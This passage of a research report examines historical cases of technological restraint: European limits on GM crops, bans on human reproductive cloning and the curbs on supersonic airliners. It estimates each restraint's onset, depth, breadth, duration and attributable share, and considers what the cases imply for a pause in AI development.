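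| Measure | Civil nuclear power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Late 1960s to 1976 | Costs began to rise; construction starts peaked |
| Depth | 50–93% | Lang's cautious projection for the world; the AEC's high forecast for the United States |
| Breadth | 35–82% of expected capacity | The United States alone; all non-communist countries |
| Duration | 30 to more than 50 years | The American gap in construction starts; the period from the first cost increases until now |
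| Attributable share | About 10–50% | American estimate, after allowing for demand and other causes |

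## Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA breeders have altered in a laboratory, typically by inserting a gene from another species. European governments have almost entirely stopped farmers from growing GM crops but still allow imports. Spain relies heavily on GM soybeans and soybean meal from the United States, Brazil and Argentina to feed its livestock, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) report *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025). EU law doesn't require a label on meat from animals fed GM crops, but it does require one on food made with GM ingredients. Most Spanish food manufacturers have removed those ingredients from their products to avoid the label.

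The case therefore resembles the slower adoption in economic growth models more than a halt to research, though European research suffered too.

### The halt on approvals

On 22 April 1998 the EU authorised MON810, a maize developed by the American company Monsanto. The maize produces its own insecticide against corn borers, larvae that tunnel through the stalks. Spanish farmers have planted it every year since. Later in 1998, the EU stopped approving new GM crops.

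In June 1999 five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) announced that they would block new approvals of genetically modified crops until the EU had stricter rules. No legislature had voted to halt approvals, but the five governments held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, where national ministers vote, and 26 were enough to prevent the required majority. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could legally have approved crops when ministers deadlocked, but chose not to.

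The stricter rules came in a 2001 directive, which required an environmental risk assessment and post-approval monitoring, and limited each approval to ten years. Laws on labelling and tracing GM products followed in 2003. In May 2004 the Commission ended the halt by approving an insect-resistant sweetcorn, though only for import.

By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay by operating an undeclared moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003. It also ruled that bans in six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe, and it did not require the EU to approve any particular crop.

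The halt lasted between three and six years, depending on which dates a modeller chooses. For the growing of GM crops, restraint has lasted longer than even six years. Since 1998 the EU has approved only one other GM crop for growing, a starch potato in 2010, and a court annulled that approval in 2013.

Other applications never received an answer. In 2001, a company applied to grow another insect-resistant maize, 1507. When ministers voted in 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it and five supported it, but under the EU's weighted voting this was not enough to approve or reject it. The Commission could again have approved the crop and did not. MON810's maker asked to renew its authorisation in 2007, and the Commission has never replied, according to Inf'OGM's *Mon810 maize and teosinte hybridisation still unmonitored*, so the old authorisation remains in force. An average approval time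 would leave out such applications because they were never decided.

In 2015 the EU passed a law that let each government ban the cultivation of GM crops without proving a risk. The French food safety agency's *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (Anses, 2026) records that nineteen governments used it to exclude all or part of their territory from the authorisation of MON810, a GM maize. The Commission still approves imports, and in September 2025 it authorised products from another GM maize. The European Parliament has voted against such authorisations, but its votes don't bind the Commission.

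### How opposition became policy

Charlie Harrison's *Go Mobilize* examines this history to judge whether protesters could win a pause in AI. It draws on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six expert historians. In the mid-1980s, most Europeans had not heard of GM technology. The first GM crops arrived in Europe in March 1996, the same month as a crisis over mad cow disease, and news of the cloning of Dolly the sheep followed in February 1997. Neither event involved GM food, but press coverage of GM food multiplied and became more hostile.

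Opposition rose in nearly every EU country between 1996 and 1999.

| Share of the public opposed | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 46% | 65% |
| Greece | 51% | 81% |
| Britain | 33% | 51% |

These polls can't separate the effect of the food scare from that of the campaigns, which expanded at the same time. Opposition was also high in many countries before 1996, particularly in the five that later blocked approvals.

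The protests were small. Activists dressed as superheroes occupied Monsanto's offices, and others destroyed test fields at night. Harrison found no demonstration in the late 1990s with tens of thousands of people. But Green parties and other sympathisers were in government in several countries, and in 1997 many governments banned crops that the EU had approved. Campaigners also pressured shops. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other major supermarkets had followed by spring 1999.

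Harrison thinks decentralisation was crucial because campaigners needed to persuade only a few national governments. Companies facing different rules in each country then began to support common European rules, and the strictest governments could block any they found too lax. The industry had plenty of money to spend on resisting. Worldwide sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and Monsanto spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign.

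Attitudes may have softened since then, at least where farmers grow the crop. Guerrero describes Spanish opinion as pragmatic, with surveys showing more concern about pesticide residues than about GM food.

### Fields and field trials

EU farmers grew 70,317 hectares of GM crops in 2024, all of it MON810, with 99% in Spain and the rest in Portugal. The world total was about 211 million hectares, so the EU had about one hectare in every 3,000. In 2025 the world total reached 216 million hectares, 70 million of them in Brazil, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. The United States grows even more, and the two countries together account for about two thirds of the total.

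Spain's GM maize area has halved since 2013, when ISAAA's *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013) reported 138,543 hectares, nearly a third of the country's maize. Spanish maize of all kinds has been in long decline, with a partial recovery since 2023, and Guerrero blames water shortages and competition from more profitable crops. No new Spanish ban caused the fall in GM maize, but Guerrero also calls MON810 obsolete, and the EU's failure to approve anything newer is a form of restraint.

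European field trials of GM crops also fell, from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Sabotage contributed by making trials more expensive (guarding one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000), but companies also had little reason to test crops they couldn't sell. In 2013 Monsanto stopped seeking permission to grow new GM crops in the EU, which it called "effectively a conventional seed market". Regulators in six European countries approved 27 trials in 2025, about a tenth of the 1997 figure, according to *Focus on Contamination Risks* by Ohne Gentechnik, a German association for GM-free food.

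### What the bans cost

*National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Hansen and Wingender, 2023) provides the best worldwide estimate. It uses a *triple-differences* design, which compares crops, countries and years at once. For example, maize yields might rise by 30% in a country that adopts GM maize, while yields of wheat, for which farmers have no GM seed, rise by 20%. In a country that bans GM crops, maize yields might rise by 22% and wheat yields by 18%. Maize gains ten percentage points on wheat in the first country and four in the second, so the estimated effect of GM seed is six points. Comparing maize with wheat removes the effect of anything that helped all crops in a country, such as better machinery, and comparing the two countries removes the effect of anything that helped maize everywhere. The estimate would still be too high if the adopting countries were improving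 their maize faster for some other reason.

Hansen and Wingender conclude that bans have limited the worldwide gain from GM crops to a third of its potential. The bans cost about $69 billion of output in 2019, compared with a realised gain of $39 billion, according to the summary in Genetic Literacy Project's *Cost of GMO bans* (2023). Without bans, the world would have produced 28% more maize and 26% more rapeseed, but only 4% more soybeans, because most big soybean growers already use GM seed.

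The $69 billion covers bans in every country, so a modeller would be wrong to treat it as Europe's loss. Hansen and Wingender find the largest benefits in poor countries. GM seed prevents losses to pests and weeds, which European farmers already limit with chemicals. The University of Copenhagen (2023), where both economists work, explains that GM seed does not raise yields under perfect conditions.

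Other estimates also average over very different farms. Han (2026), in *GM Crops and Trade Policies*, cites a review of farm surveys and field trials that found yields 22% higher and profits 68% higher with GM crops. Han also cites an estimate that GM crops had raised farm income by $261.3 billion worldwide by 2020, which works out at about $112 per hectare per year. The EU grows roughly 10 million hectares of maize. If a third of that area had been GM, as in Spain in 2013, and had raised income by that average, European farmers would have gained just under $400 million a year, or less than a dollar per EU resident. At American adoption rates, the gain would have been about $1 billion.

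These figures are crude and leave out rapeseed, sugar beet and crops that companies never developed for Europe. Still, they suggest that restraint was cheap, especially since livestock farmers could import GM feed. Europe's long refusal to grow GM crops is therefore weak evidence against Erdil and Besiroglu's view that competition between countries will undermine AI regulation.

### How much of the gap restraint explains

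More than 90% of American maize is GM. In 2020, EU farmers grew 102,000 hectares of GM maize, which was 1% of EU maize. Restraint can't explain the whole gap if European farmers would have wanted less GM maize than American farmers anyway. The table uses three assumptions about how much they would have planted without restraint.

| GM share of EU maize without restraint | GM area in hectares | Shortfall in 2020 | Share of the gap with America due to restraint |
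|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in the United States | 9.2 million | 99% | 100% |
| One third, as in Spain in 2013 | 3.4 million | 97% | 36% |
| One tenth | 1.0 million | 90% | 10% |

Spain's adoption rate is probably too high to apply to insect-resistant maize in the rest of Europe. About three quarters of Spanish GM maize grows in the Ebro valley, where corn borers are endemic, and the pest is a smaller problem further north. But restraint also lowers the Spanish rate, because farmers there can't choose herbicide-tolerant maize, which is popular in the Americas. Nobody has measured which of these opposing errors is larger.

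Countries without bans provide useful evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Nine governments did not opt out in 2015, yet farmers grow GM maize in only two of those countries. Finland and Estonia have little use for it. Romanian farmers, however, grew more than 100,000 hectares of GM soybeans in 2006 and had to stop when the country joined the EU in 2007. They had already found the seed worth buying and planting, so restraint caused nearly all of the lost cultivation.

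Farmers in countries that allow cultivation may face other obstacles. Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021), an excerpt from an earlier USDA report, mentions the threat of activists destroying crops and the difficulty of selling the harvest. Some governments also impose *coexistence* rules to keep GM and conventional crops apart. *Report on the repercussions associated with traceability* (2024) finds such rules costly enough in some member states to prevent cultivation. A required buffer strip of fixed width takes up a larger share of a small field, so Europe's many small farms would have had less to gain from GM seed than American farms under the same rule.

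It is debatable whether the supermarkets' refusal counts as restraint. Early GM food was slightly cheaper to produce but offered shoppers little else, so it may simply have failed commercially. However, the supermarkets withdrew GM ingredients after an organised campaign, at a time when governments were banning the crops, so public opposition was at least part of the reason.

Trade protection is a weaker explanation than it first appears. A government protecting its farmers from American competition would block imported grain and let them plant the best seed available, and the EU did nearly the opposite. Protecting pesticide sales from insect-resistant crops is also a doubtful motive, because two of the three companies that held about half of the GM seed market, Syngenta and Aventis, were European. Harrison also rejects the idea of an alliance between environmentalists and protectionists,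 and thinks the campaigners defeated the business interests involved. Slow import approvals do hinder American exporters, so protection may have helped sustain some of the rules without being the reason for them.

### The 2026 law on gene editing

The EU has now relaxed its rules for *new genomic techniques*, which include gene editing. Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen point and need not add a gene from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the existing GMO laws. The Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and the Parliament and Council adopted them on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the GMO laws still cover gene-edited plants.

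The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) summarises the regulation's two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. They will be exempt from most GMO rules, though their seed bags must carry a label. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and governments may still ban farmers from growing them. Testbiotech, a group that opposes the change, cites estimates in *Carte blanche for a disruptive technology?* (2026) that over 90% of gene-edited plants could avoid a mandatory environmental risk assessment.

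Six governments opposed the regulation in the Council and three, including Germany's, abstained, according to the Council of the EU (2026). It passed narrowly, since the remaining states have about 66.5% of the EU's population and it needed 65%. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported in September that Slovakia had asked the Court of Justice to overturn the regulation, and that a group led by a German organic plant-breeding association had filed a separate case.

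If the courts uphold the regulation, restraint will therefore end for most gene-edited plants, but not for the crops that Europeans began protesting against in the 1990s. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make their own insecticide can't enter category 1 even if they are gene-edited, and nearly all GM crops grown elsewhere have one or both of these traits. *Review 606* from GMWatch, a campaign site unsympathetic to the industry, also says that companies have not managed to roll back the restrictions on existing GM crops.

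Fields will not change quickly in 2028 either. Eisenbeis, Gelinsky and Moldenhauer (2025) found in *New GMOs Market Report* that only three gene-edited crops were being grown anywhere. They work for or with groups that promote GM-free food and have an interest in making the technology look unpromising, but a count of crops is easy to check. European breeders also have to rebuild their research. Guerrero expects no new GM plants developed in Spain to reach the market within five years.

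### A precedent for pausing AI

Harrison chose GM crops as a precedent because campaigners overcame powerful companies without a disaster like Fukushima to point to. Harrison concludes that it would be difficult for protests to bring about a pause in AI led by the United States alone within about five years. The main obstacle in 2023 was a lack of political allies. Polls already showed considerable support for a pause, and the GM protests suggest that a small movement can succeed if it has allies in government and a shocking event changes the public mood.

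Two of the methods that worked against GM crops may not work against AI. The first was the supermarket boycott, which hurt seed companies immediately because they depended on selling their product. Harrison argues that AI developers care less about short-term profit, pointing out that OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022. That argument weakens once developers pay for their chips largely out of sales. The second method was to win over individual governments and let strict rules spread. In the United States, a developer facing strict rules on training in California could move to Texas.

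AI campaigners have one advantage over the GM campaigners. Harrison, posting as charlieh943, notes that many AI researchers are protesting, whereas Greenpeace, farmers and others led the GM protests, and people working in biotechnology played no comparable role.

The study has limits. Harrison spent only ten more hours on the lessons for AI and discloses having taken part in AI protests. More importantly, the case was chosen because protest succeeded, so it can show how a pause might happen but not how likely one is. To estimate that likelihood, a forecaster would also need to count the campaigns that failed.

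The European campaign also did little to stop development elsewhere. If EU farmers had planted GM maize at the American rate, the world's GM area would be only about 4% larger. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Environmental Case for Genetically Engineered Crops* argues that the EU may have discouraged other countries too, since some feared losing aid or trade. But China's GM area grew by 79% in 2025. A similar refusal by one region to use AI would delay a milestone only by reducing developers' sales.

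### The five measures

The depth in the table compares EU maize with American adoption, so a modeller has to multiply it by the attributable share of 36%. A modeller who starts from the Spanish rate instead would use a depth of 97% and leave out the 36%, because both adjust for the same difference in demand.

| Measure | GM crops in Europe | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 1997–99, one to three years after the first GM crops arrived | First national bans; the five governments' block |
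| Depth | 99% for planting; 79–90% for field trials | American adoption of GM maize; trials in 1997 compared with 2002 and 2025 |
| Breadth | About 4% of the world's potential GM area; up to two thirds of the potential gain | EU maize alone; bans in all countries |
| Duration | 3–6 years for the halt on approvals; more than 27 years for cultivation | Different datings of the halt; June 1999 until now |
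| Attributable share | 10–100%, or 36% at Spain's adoption rate | How much GM maize EU farmers would have planted without restraint |

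## Human reproductive cloning

Farmers elsewhere planted more GM crops while European governments kept them out of their fields, but no country has a verified cloned child, including the many that never banned human cloning. It is hard to tell whether this reflects restraint or a lack of interest, because cloning a person is difficult, dangerous and of little use to almost anyone.

### Moving a nucleus into an egg

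To clone an adult animal, a technician removes the nucleus, which holds nearly all of the DNA, from an unfertilised egg, then fuses the egg with a body cell from the animal. An electric pulse or a chemical makes the egg divide as if a sperm had fertilised it. Biologists call this procedure *somatic cell nuclear transfer*.

Dolly, a sheep born in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Her makers wanted a better way to produce genetically modified livestock (Sinclair, 2021, *Dolly at 25… is she '… still goin' strong?'*). According to *Human reproductive cloning* (Greely, 2020), 250 attempts failed before her. News of her birth broke on 23 February 1997.

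Most cloning attempts fail because a body cell's DNA carries chemical marks suited to the cell's original function, and the egg only partly resets them. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports abnormal patterns of these marks in cloned monkey embryos and abnormal placentas in the pregnancies that lasted. It puts the live birth rate from cloning at 1–3% in most mammals and 5–20% in cattle.

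In January 2018, Chinese researchers reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, two macaques from about 80 embryos and six pregnancies. A year later, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) reported five more, from 325 embryos and 65 surrogate mothers, in *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*. Rhesus macaques proved harder to clone. Liao and colleagues transferred 484 cloned embryos to 96 surrogates and got one live birth, an infant that died within a day. They then moved the inner cells of cloned embryos into the outer shells of fertilised ones, so that a normal embryo supplied most of the placenta. This produced one healthy male, but in humans each attempt would use up a second embryo.

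The 2019 experiment needed 65 embryos and 13 surrogates for each monkey born. A fertility clinic collects perhaps 10 to 20 eggs at a time, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). At the monkeys' success rate, one human clone would require 13 women willing to attempt a pregnancy and at least four egg collections, even if every egg became an embryo. The child might also be ill. Of the 318 cloned piglets recorded in *Factors influencing the efficiency of generating genetically engineered pigs by nuclear transfer*, 243 were alive at birth and only 97 were healthy, though the genetic engineering may have caused some of the harm.

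### Cloning for cells

In *reproductive cloning*, a doctor transfers the cloned embryo to a womb. In *therapeutic* or *research cloning*, scientists grow the embryo for five or six days and take stem cells from it, hoping to make tissue that a patient's immune system will accept. The first steps are identical. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) notes that for people who believe life begins at fertilisation, research cloning is reproductive too. This disagreement later defeated a treaty.

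Research cloning took much longer than people expected in 1997. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs before it reported in 2013 that it had made cloned human embryos that lived long enough to yield stem cells. Mitalipov did not try to start a pregnancy with them. By then scientists could also turn ordinary skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without an egg or an embryo, so there was much less reason to clone human embryos.

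### Bans within months of Dolly

In March 1997 President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. A commission he had asked for advice agreed that the technique was not yet safe to use in people. Other governments rushed to pass bans or pointed to laws they already had. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural organisation, adopted a declaration against reproductive cloning the same year. In 1998 the Council of Europe added a protocol to its bioethics convention that prohibits creating a person "genetically identical to another human being, whether living or dead" (quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*).

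The international measures have little force. UNESCO's declaration is voluntary, and Langlois reports that only 23 of the Council of Europe's 47 members had ratified the protocol. In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. Some governments would accept only a ban on all cloning, because they thought a narrower one would endorse research cloning, which others wanted to keep legal. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the debate until 2005, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*.

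On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning*. Fewer than half of all members voted for it. The declaration asks states to prohibit cloning insofar as it is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government can read that as covering all cloning or very little. Britain voted against the text because it did not explicitly allow research cloning, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

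UNESCO made another attempt at a treaty. Its working group recommended one in 2008, withdrew the recommendation in 2009 and renewed it in 2010, but UNESCO dropped the matter in 2011. By then Germany, which had asked for a treaty in 2001, was among the countries that preferred the status quo.

By a commonly cited count, about 70 countries ban human reproductive cloning and more than 100 do not. The figure is rough, partly because most of the laws refer to nuclear transfer and may not cover newer methods. The United States has no comprehensive national policy, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) maintains that cloning a person requires its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. Some states ban all cloning, and others ban only reproductive cloning.

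### Claims of success

Several people announced that they would clone a human anyway. Richard Seed, a physicist, seems to have taken no steps towards doing so. Two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, said they had started pregnancies but never announced a birth. The Raëlians, a religious group who believed that aliens had told them to clone humans, founded an organisation called Clonaid. After the FDA stopped work at its laboratory in West Virginia, Clonaid moved to the Bahamas. In December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 clones. It allowed no independent tests, although comparing the child's DNA with the donor's would have shown whether she was a clone.

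In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk made a more credible claim, that he had derived stem cells from cloned human embryos. Many people took this as a sign that cloned babies were close, but by the end of 2005 it was clear that the work was fraudulent.

Zavos said that he had grown cloned embryos to four cells. Even an honest report of this could mislead readers about whether the cloning had worked. *Attempts at reproductive cloning ongoing* (2006), a post on the site of the religious magazine First Things, quotes Bill Hurlbut's explanation that an egg without a working nucleus can divide a few times using molecules already stored in it. Zavos also said he had tried to start pregnancies in several women, without success.

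Technical limits are enough to explain these failures. Before 2013 nobody could reliably keep a cloned human embryo alive for even a week, so a clinic that tried in 2002 would almost certainly have failed even where cloning was legal. The lack of announced attempts since 2013 is harder to explain. Greely, a law professor at Stanford, called it "a real mystery" in 2020. Many countries still had no ban, grieving parents still wanted their children back, and the number of egocentric billionaires had grown.

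### The gene-edited children of 2018

Scientists had a similar taboo against editing the DNA of embryos that would become children, because those children would pass the changes on to their descendants. The taboo lasted about six years after the gene-editing tool CRISPR became available in 2012. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. A court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

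One ambitious scientist was therefore enough to break a norm that nearly all of his colleagues supported. No one is known to have broken the norm against cloning, and the most obvious reason is that cloning is technically harder. The scientist could add an editing tool to ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF), whereas someone cloning a person has to make a body cell's DNA behave like an embryo's. This difficulty probably explains some of the absence of cloning that people credit to the bans.

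American companies are now pursuing embryo editing openly. Preventive has raised $30 million, and its investors include Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, according to Fortune (2025). KQED reports that Preventive's founder denies having found a couple to take part and says preclinical research must come first. Undark cites a report that the company has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Two competitors, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, have closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a news report on the Center for Genetics and Society's site. A founder of Manhattan Genomics has since started Origin Genomics. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) described both Origin and Preventive as still active in May.

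In the United States, the main legal obstacle to trials of edited embryos is a clause that Congress has attached to its annual spending bills for roughly a decade. The clause keeps the FDA from considering such trials, and it lapses unless Congress renews it. Ten renewals in a row don't show that the policy is permanent, since a clause with a 7% chance of lapsing each year would survive ten renewals about half the time. Private licensing adds some restraint, as the Broad Institute, which licenses several leading editing tools, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes in humans.

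The professional norm also seems to have weakened. In 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported editing human embryos that were not meant for pregnancy. Alexis Komor, a stem cell researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American academics. Most of the embryos had different DNA in different cells after editing, and the team considers clinical use premature.

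Medical need doesn't explain the companies' interest. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve parents who would pass a genetic disease to every embryo. Other couples at risk can use IVF and choose a healthy embryo. Some enthusiasts say they want taller or more intelligent children. Greely suggests that editing may have drawn attention away from cloning because cloning offers only a copy of someone who already exists.

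### How much restraint was needed

Weak demand is a serious rival explanation. An army could get any military advantage of clones sooner by recruiting adults. Infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm. Companies that clone pets and livestock survive, but their markets are small. Langlois finds that most people on both sides of the ethical debate think it would be wrong to attempt human cloning for now, because of the danger to mother and child. On this view, the bans needed little enforcement because hardly anyone wanted to clone a human and nobody could.

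A defender of cloning could reply that prohibition helped keep it dangerous by stopping the research that would have made it safe. Some evidence supports this. For three decades Congress has barred federal funding for most research that creates or destroys human embryos, and France, Germany and Canada prohibit cloned human embryos altogether. Fertility clinics also handle far more human embryos than any laboratory handles monkey embryos, so they might have improved cloning techniques faster than the monkey laboratories have.

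But scientists were free to clone animals throughout this period, and almost three decades after Dolly, the success rate in most species is still a few per cent. A funding ban also doesn't end research. Egli's team funded its work with money from a Prague institute, a Korean fund, a New York foundation and a genetic testing company. Prohibition may have delayed safe human cloning, but there is little reason to think that cloning would be routine without it.

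Dates give a rough upper limit on restraint's share of the delay. The Center for Genetics and Society's policy page records estimates that, if no one prevented it, a human clone might be born at once or within five to ten years. Counting ten years from Dolly's announcement gives 2007, so by the longest of these estimates a first birth is now 19 years late. Nobody could produce a usable cloned human embryo until 2013, so restraint could explain at most the other 13 years, or about 70% of the delay. If a birth became realistic only with the cloned monkeys of 2018, restraint could explain at most eight years, or about 40%. These limits would be higher if bans also slowed embryo research before 2013. In either case, danger and lack of interest could explain nearly all of the time attributed here to restraint.

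The share also depends on whether the outcome is a first cloned birth or a cloning industry. A first birth needs one rich client, a willing doctor and enough surrogates. Several people were eager to try around 2000, so fear of prison and professional disgrace may well have deterred others who would have tried later. An industry would need thousands of customers and probably would not exist even if every country allowed cloning.

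### The five measures

The depth of 100% is exact only because there have been no verified births. Even without restraint, there would probably have been very few.

| Measure | Human reproductive cloning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 1997, 16 years before anyone cloned a usable human embryo | First bans after Dolly; Mitalipov's embryos |
| Depth | 100% of births | No verified birth |
| Breadth | About 70 countries by law; the whole world in practice | Commonly cited count of bans; no verified birth anywhere |
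| Duration | 29 years of bans; 13 years in which an attempt had a realistic starting point | 1997 until now; 2013 until now |
| Attributable share | Near zero to about 70% of the delay in a first birth | Danger and weak demand explain everything; restraint explains every year since 2013 |

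## Supersonic airliners

Unlike human cloning, supersonic passenger flight became a commercial service. Concorde, which Britain and France developed together, carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from January 1976 until October 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. In 1971 Congress stopped funding an American rival to Concorde, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. Both decisions worked against supersonic airliners, but oil prices rose steeply within months of the second, so it is hard to tell how much either one mattered.

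### The fleet that forecasters expected

Fear of a foreign competitor started the American programme. Horwitch writes that FAA head Najeeb Halaby warned President Kennedy in 1962 that a successful Concorde would eliminate more than 50,000 American jobs, and that a president might have to fly in a foreign aircraft. Kennedy committed the government to the programme in June 1963, days after Pan American took options on six Concordes. Boeing later won the contract with a design for 300 passengers.

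Sales expectations grew as the programme progressed. In the mid-1960s, Time's *Aviation* reported that estimates of the world market had doubled from 200 aircraft to 400. *The Supersonic Transport*, an FAA paper by Powers and Power from about 1967, put the potential market at up to 1,200. Airlines held 74 options on Concorde when it first flew, and had ordered 122 of the American aircraft, according to HistoryLink. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. The Soviet Tu-144, the only other supersonic airliner, carried passengers for about seven months.

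| Expectation | Aircraft | Shortfall, with 14 in service |
|---|---|---|
| Market estimate before the mid-1960s revision | 200 | 93% |
| Market estimate after the revision | 400 | 96.5% |
| FAA's potential market | 1,200 | 99% |
| Options and orders for both aircraft | 196 | 93% |

The order books are a weak baseline because airlines could withdraw cheaply and some had reserved both aircraft. The FAA produced its figure while promoting the programme.

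### Testing the boom on a city

An aircraft that flies faster than sound creates shock waves along its length. On the way down they merge into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, and people on the ground hear a crack like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, so a flight from New York to Los Angeles would be audible along most of its route. Powers and Power note the common mistaken belief that the boom happens only once, when the aircraft "breaks the sound barrier".

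Flying higher weakens the sonic boom, but an airliner must be heavy to carry enough paying passengers, and extra weight makes the boom stronger. Powers and Power acknowledge that designers of the first supersonic airliners accepted somewhat louder booms to improve the economics, because those aircraft were mainly for international routes. The quietest of three shapes that Powers and Power compare had too much drag to make a good airliner.

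In February 1964 the FAA began sending fighter jets over Oklahoma City to find out what people would tolerate. The jets produced eight sonic booms a day, at a calculated pressure of 1.5 to 2.0 pounds per square foot, while instruments in 11 houses recorded the effects and interviewers questioned residents. Powers and Power say the test lasted three months, but 1,253 flights at eight a day would take 157 days, which is closer to the six months given in other accounts.

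The FAA received about 15,000 complaints. Near the end of the tests, about three quarters of surveyed residents said they could live with eight booms a day indefinitely, and about a quarter said they could not. The city was a favourable place to ask because many of its jobs depended on an FAA centre and an air force base. But residents got nothing in return for the noise, whereas people living under a real route might have used the flights.

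Later tests at the White Sands missile range suggested that annoyance was a bigger problem than damage. Powers and Power report that 680 successive booms at 5 pounds per square foot caused no plaster cracks. The result did little to help the programme politically. Most people in Oklahoma City were willing to put up with the booms, but if a quarter of the population under every air route had objected, the programme would have faced a very large number of angry voters.

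### Congress stops paying

William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, and national environmental groups joined the campaign in 1970. They argued that the aircraft would be intolerably loud near airports, that its exhaust could damage the ozone layer, and that it might alter the climate. Senator William Proxmire also attacked the aircraft as a waste of public money.

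The Senate rejected further funding in December 1970. A compromise kept the project going until the following March, when the House voted 218 to 204 against it and confirmed the decision in a 215 to 204 roll call, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported. Six days later, the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*. Seventeen Republican senators, more than a third of the party's members there, broke with President Nixon (Time's *The Congress*). If six representatives and three senators had switched sides, the roll call and the Senate vote would both have been reversed.

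The House changed its mind in May. Nixon welcomed this in his *Statement About House Approval Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* (The American Presidency Project), and repeated his promise that production would not begin until all environmental concerns had been satisfied. The Senate then removed the $85.3 million from the bill by a much wider margin, 58 to 37 (Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*). By then the government had spent nearly $1 billion, according to a 2019 history of scientists' part in the debate, also called *The Supersonic Transport*.

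It is debatable whether ending a subsidy is deliberate restraint, and this vote counts as restraint only in part. Congress did not forbid Boeing to continue with its own money, and no private investor took over. Congress also had a financial reason to stop, apart from the environmental case, because the government expected to recover its investment only after the 300th delivery and airlines had ordered 122. But many who voted against the aircraft objected to its expected effects, and the prospect of restrictions on sonic booms had made it a worse investment.

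### The ban over land

The 1973 rule is a much clearer case. It prohibited civil flight above Mach 1, the speed of sound, anywhere in the United States without special authorisation. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) attributes the rule to the public backlash against the boom tests. The FAA explained in 1973 that it was acting because researchers could not identify a level of boom that people would accept, not because it objected to speed itself. In 1978 it also barred supersonic aircraft flying to or from American airports from letting their booms reach the coast. Many other countries adopted similar rules, which largely confined Concorde's supersonic flying to the oceans.

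Because the rule limited speed and not noise, an aircraft that made no audible boom would still have been illegal. A manufacturer that spent heavily on eliminating the boom would still have had to persuade the FAA to change the rule before selling any aircraft for overland routes. The special authorisations were meant to let companies demonstrate quieter flight, but the FAA has issued only four, the first in 2003.

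### Fuel and the price of time

A full Concorde burned about 17 litres of fuel per passenger for every 100 kilometres, while a full Boeing 747 of the 1970s burned about 6. The Aerospace Industries Association, which supported the American supersonic airliner, used a measure that left out fuel. It multiplied seats by speed and concluded that the airliner would be twice as productive as a jumbo jet.

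Crude oil roughly quadrupled in price between October 1973 and January 1974. On a 4,000-kilometre flight from New York to Los Angeles, had the law allowed it, Concorde would have used about 440 litres (116 US gallons) more fuel per seat than a 747. At 12 cents a gallon, roughly the price before the crisis, the extra fuel would have cost $14. If jet fuel had risen as much as crude, it would have cost $56.

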